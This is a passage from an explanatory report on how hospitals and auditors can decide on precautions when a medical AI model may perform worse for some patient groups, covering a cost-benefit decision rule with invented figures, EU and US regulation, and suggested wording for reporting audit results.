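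Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much harm or effort acting on a finding involves. Withholding a cancer drug can shorten a life, while a second look at an X-ray takes a few minutes. Ninomiya and colleagues partly allow for this in their scheme for lung cancer guidelines. They rate credibility, then add points for the effect's impact on treatment decisions and for the risk of harm. But a low credibility rating ends the assessment before anyone considers harm, which rules out even a very easy precaution.

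### A decision rule

A simple rule is to take a step if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the gap is real. H is the net benefit of the step if the gap is real, after subtracting what the step costs, and C is the loss if it is not. Rearranging gives a minimum probability for each step:

p > C / (H + C)

Suppose a hospital suspects that a disparity in its model causes 10 extra missed cases a year in one group. A confirmatory test will take a year. The invented figures below cover that year and convert all losses, including staff time, into missed cases.

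| Step | Net benefit if the gap is real (H) | Loss if it is not (C) | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the group's results | 1.9 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Have a specialist review the group's X-rays | 7 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Retrain the model | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| Stop using the model for the group | 2 | 8 | 80% |

Specialist review would catch 8 of the 10 extra missed cases but take up time that could have caught one case elsewhere. Without the model, doctors would miss 2 fewer cases than a model with the gap, but 8 more than a model without it. Stopping use of the model therefore makes sense only if the gap is very likely.

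ICEMAN's low band corresponds to a probability of roughly 25 to 50%. At either end of that range, monitoring and review are worthwhile here, while retraining and stopping are not, so the hospital doesn't need a more exact probability. The bands are only expert estimates, and Schandelmaier and colleagues advise against reporting credibility as a percentage.

When several steps pass, the hospital should compare p × H − (1 − p) × C for each. At a probability of 90%, the expected benefit is 1 case for stopping the model and 6.2 cases for specialist review, so review is still the better choice.

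The time needed for a confirmatory test also matters. If the test took a month instead of a year, retraining could prevent less than one missed case before the result arrived, but its cost would still equal that of five missed cases, so the hospital should wait. Monitoring and review are easier to start early because their costs end when the hospital stops them.

By this reasoning, the present evidence about pacemakers does not justify retraining a hospital's X-ray model. A hospital that asks a language model which patients might become belligerent could stop asking until someone has run the paired test, unless it has good evidence that the answers help. For A5, a hospital could have a specialist check all of the model's positive calls, since those outside the cluster seem about as unreliable as those inside it.

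#### How a precaution can harm the group

If the gap is false and the hospital in the example stops using its model for the group, all 8 extra missed cases occur in the group the hospital meant to protect.

Smaller steps can also do harm. If a hospital followed the suggestion, based on cluster A0, to assess men with a high BMI manually, those men might wait longer for no benefit, because the labelled data showed no unusual drop in sensitivity for men or for patients with a very high BMI. Relying more on human judgement isn't always fairer either, since doctors have been less likely to give Black patients pain medication for comparable pain.

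Even an instruction in the prompt can backfire. When Ahsan and Wallace told the model not to make assumptions based on race, its answers on cocaine abuse shifted significantly towards "Yes" for White patients. An auditor should therefore remeasure the outcome for every group after any change, including a reversible one.

### What current rules require

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor a device's performance and safety throughout its lifetime under a surveillance plan, and to act if the device may put patients at increased risk, according to Bissoto and colleagues' summary of Articles 83 and 84. A model that misses much more disease in one group would seem to meet that condition.

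Bissoto and colleagues propose assigning each new patient to a discovered cluster and issuing an alert if the model performed poorly on that cluster. This could work for clusters formed without the model's predictions. With A5, a doctor would mostly learn from the alert that the model had classified the X-ray as positive.

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases (Article 10) and to supply instructions that include, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups (Article 13). Other articles cover human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and monitoring after sale.

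These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm summary Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services, which would include models that screen CVs.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, which currently includes medical devices.

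Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by that month, and it covers quality management. Providers who follow such standards are presumed to comply with the law, but there is not yet an official European standard for testing subgroup performance.

The 2028 date, in its present form, may never apply to medical AI. In early December 2026, Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that the European Parliament's health committee had adopted its position on reforming the medical device rules. The position is not law. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations with a commercial interest in mandatory testing, criticised it for making exceptions to the AI Act. The association had already warned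 in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could remove medical devices from the Act.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices report performance for relevant subgroups, for example by sex, age, race and clinical site. FDA guidance doesn't legally bind manufacturers. The agency had approved 1,247 AI-assisted devices by May 2025.

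TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for researchers who publish prediction models, recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. It covers what a paper should contain, not whether a hospital may use the model.

None of these rules gives a maximum gap or a way to judge a group that an algorithm found. They also mainly bind manufacturers, providers and users, so an outside auditor is largely free to choose a method. A manufacturer can more easily act on a measured difference in errors than on a description of a latent.

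### How to word the result

Schandelmaier and colleagues recommend stating the result, its credibility and the main reasons for doubt, in wording close to the instrument's own. An auditor can do the same. For the race latent, an exploratory report could read:

> A search of about 16,000 latents in [model and version] found one that responds to mentions of Black patients and to violence. Strengthening it made the model flag more patients as likely to become belligerent. The credibility of a racial gap in the model's ordinary answers is low, mainly because no test has compared those answers for Black and White patients. This is an exploratory finding. Results from a registered test on new notes are due by [date].

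If that test confirmed the gap, the report could read as follows, with invented results:

> Among patients with no recorded aggression, [model and version] wrongly flagged 17% of 800 Black patients and 10% of 4,000 White patients, a gap of 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 9.8). In the plan registered on [date], we predicted a higher rate for Black patients and set a minimum gap of 3 points. We did not use these patients' data in the search, and this was the only hypothesis we tested on them. We rate the credibility of the gap as moderate because no other hospital has tested it. The result applies to this prompt and hospital, and does not show that the latent causes the gap.

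If the rates were 11% and 10% instead, "the model is not biased" would claim too much. A more accurate version is:

> The test did not confirm a gap of more than 3 percentage points. The observed gap was 1 point (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 3.4), so the data are compatible with no gap and with one slightly above the 3-point minimum.
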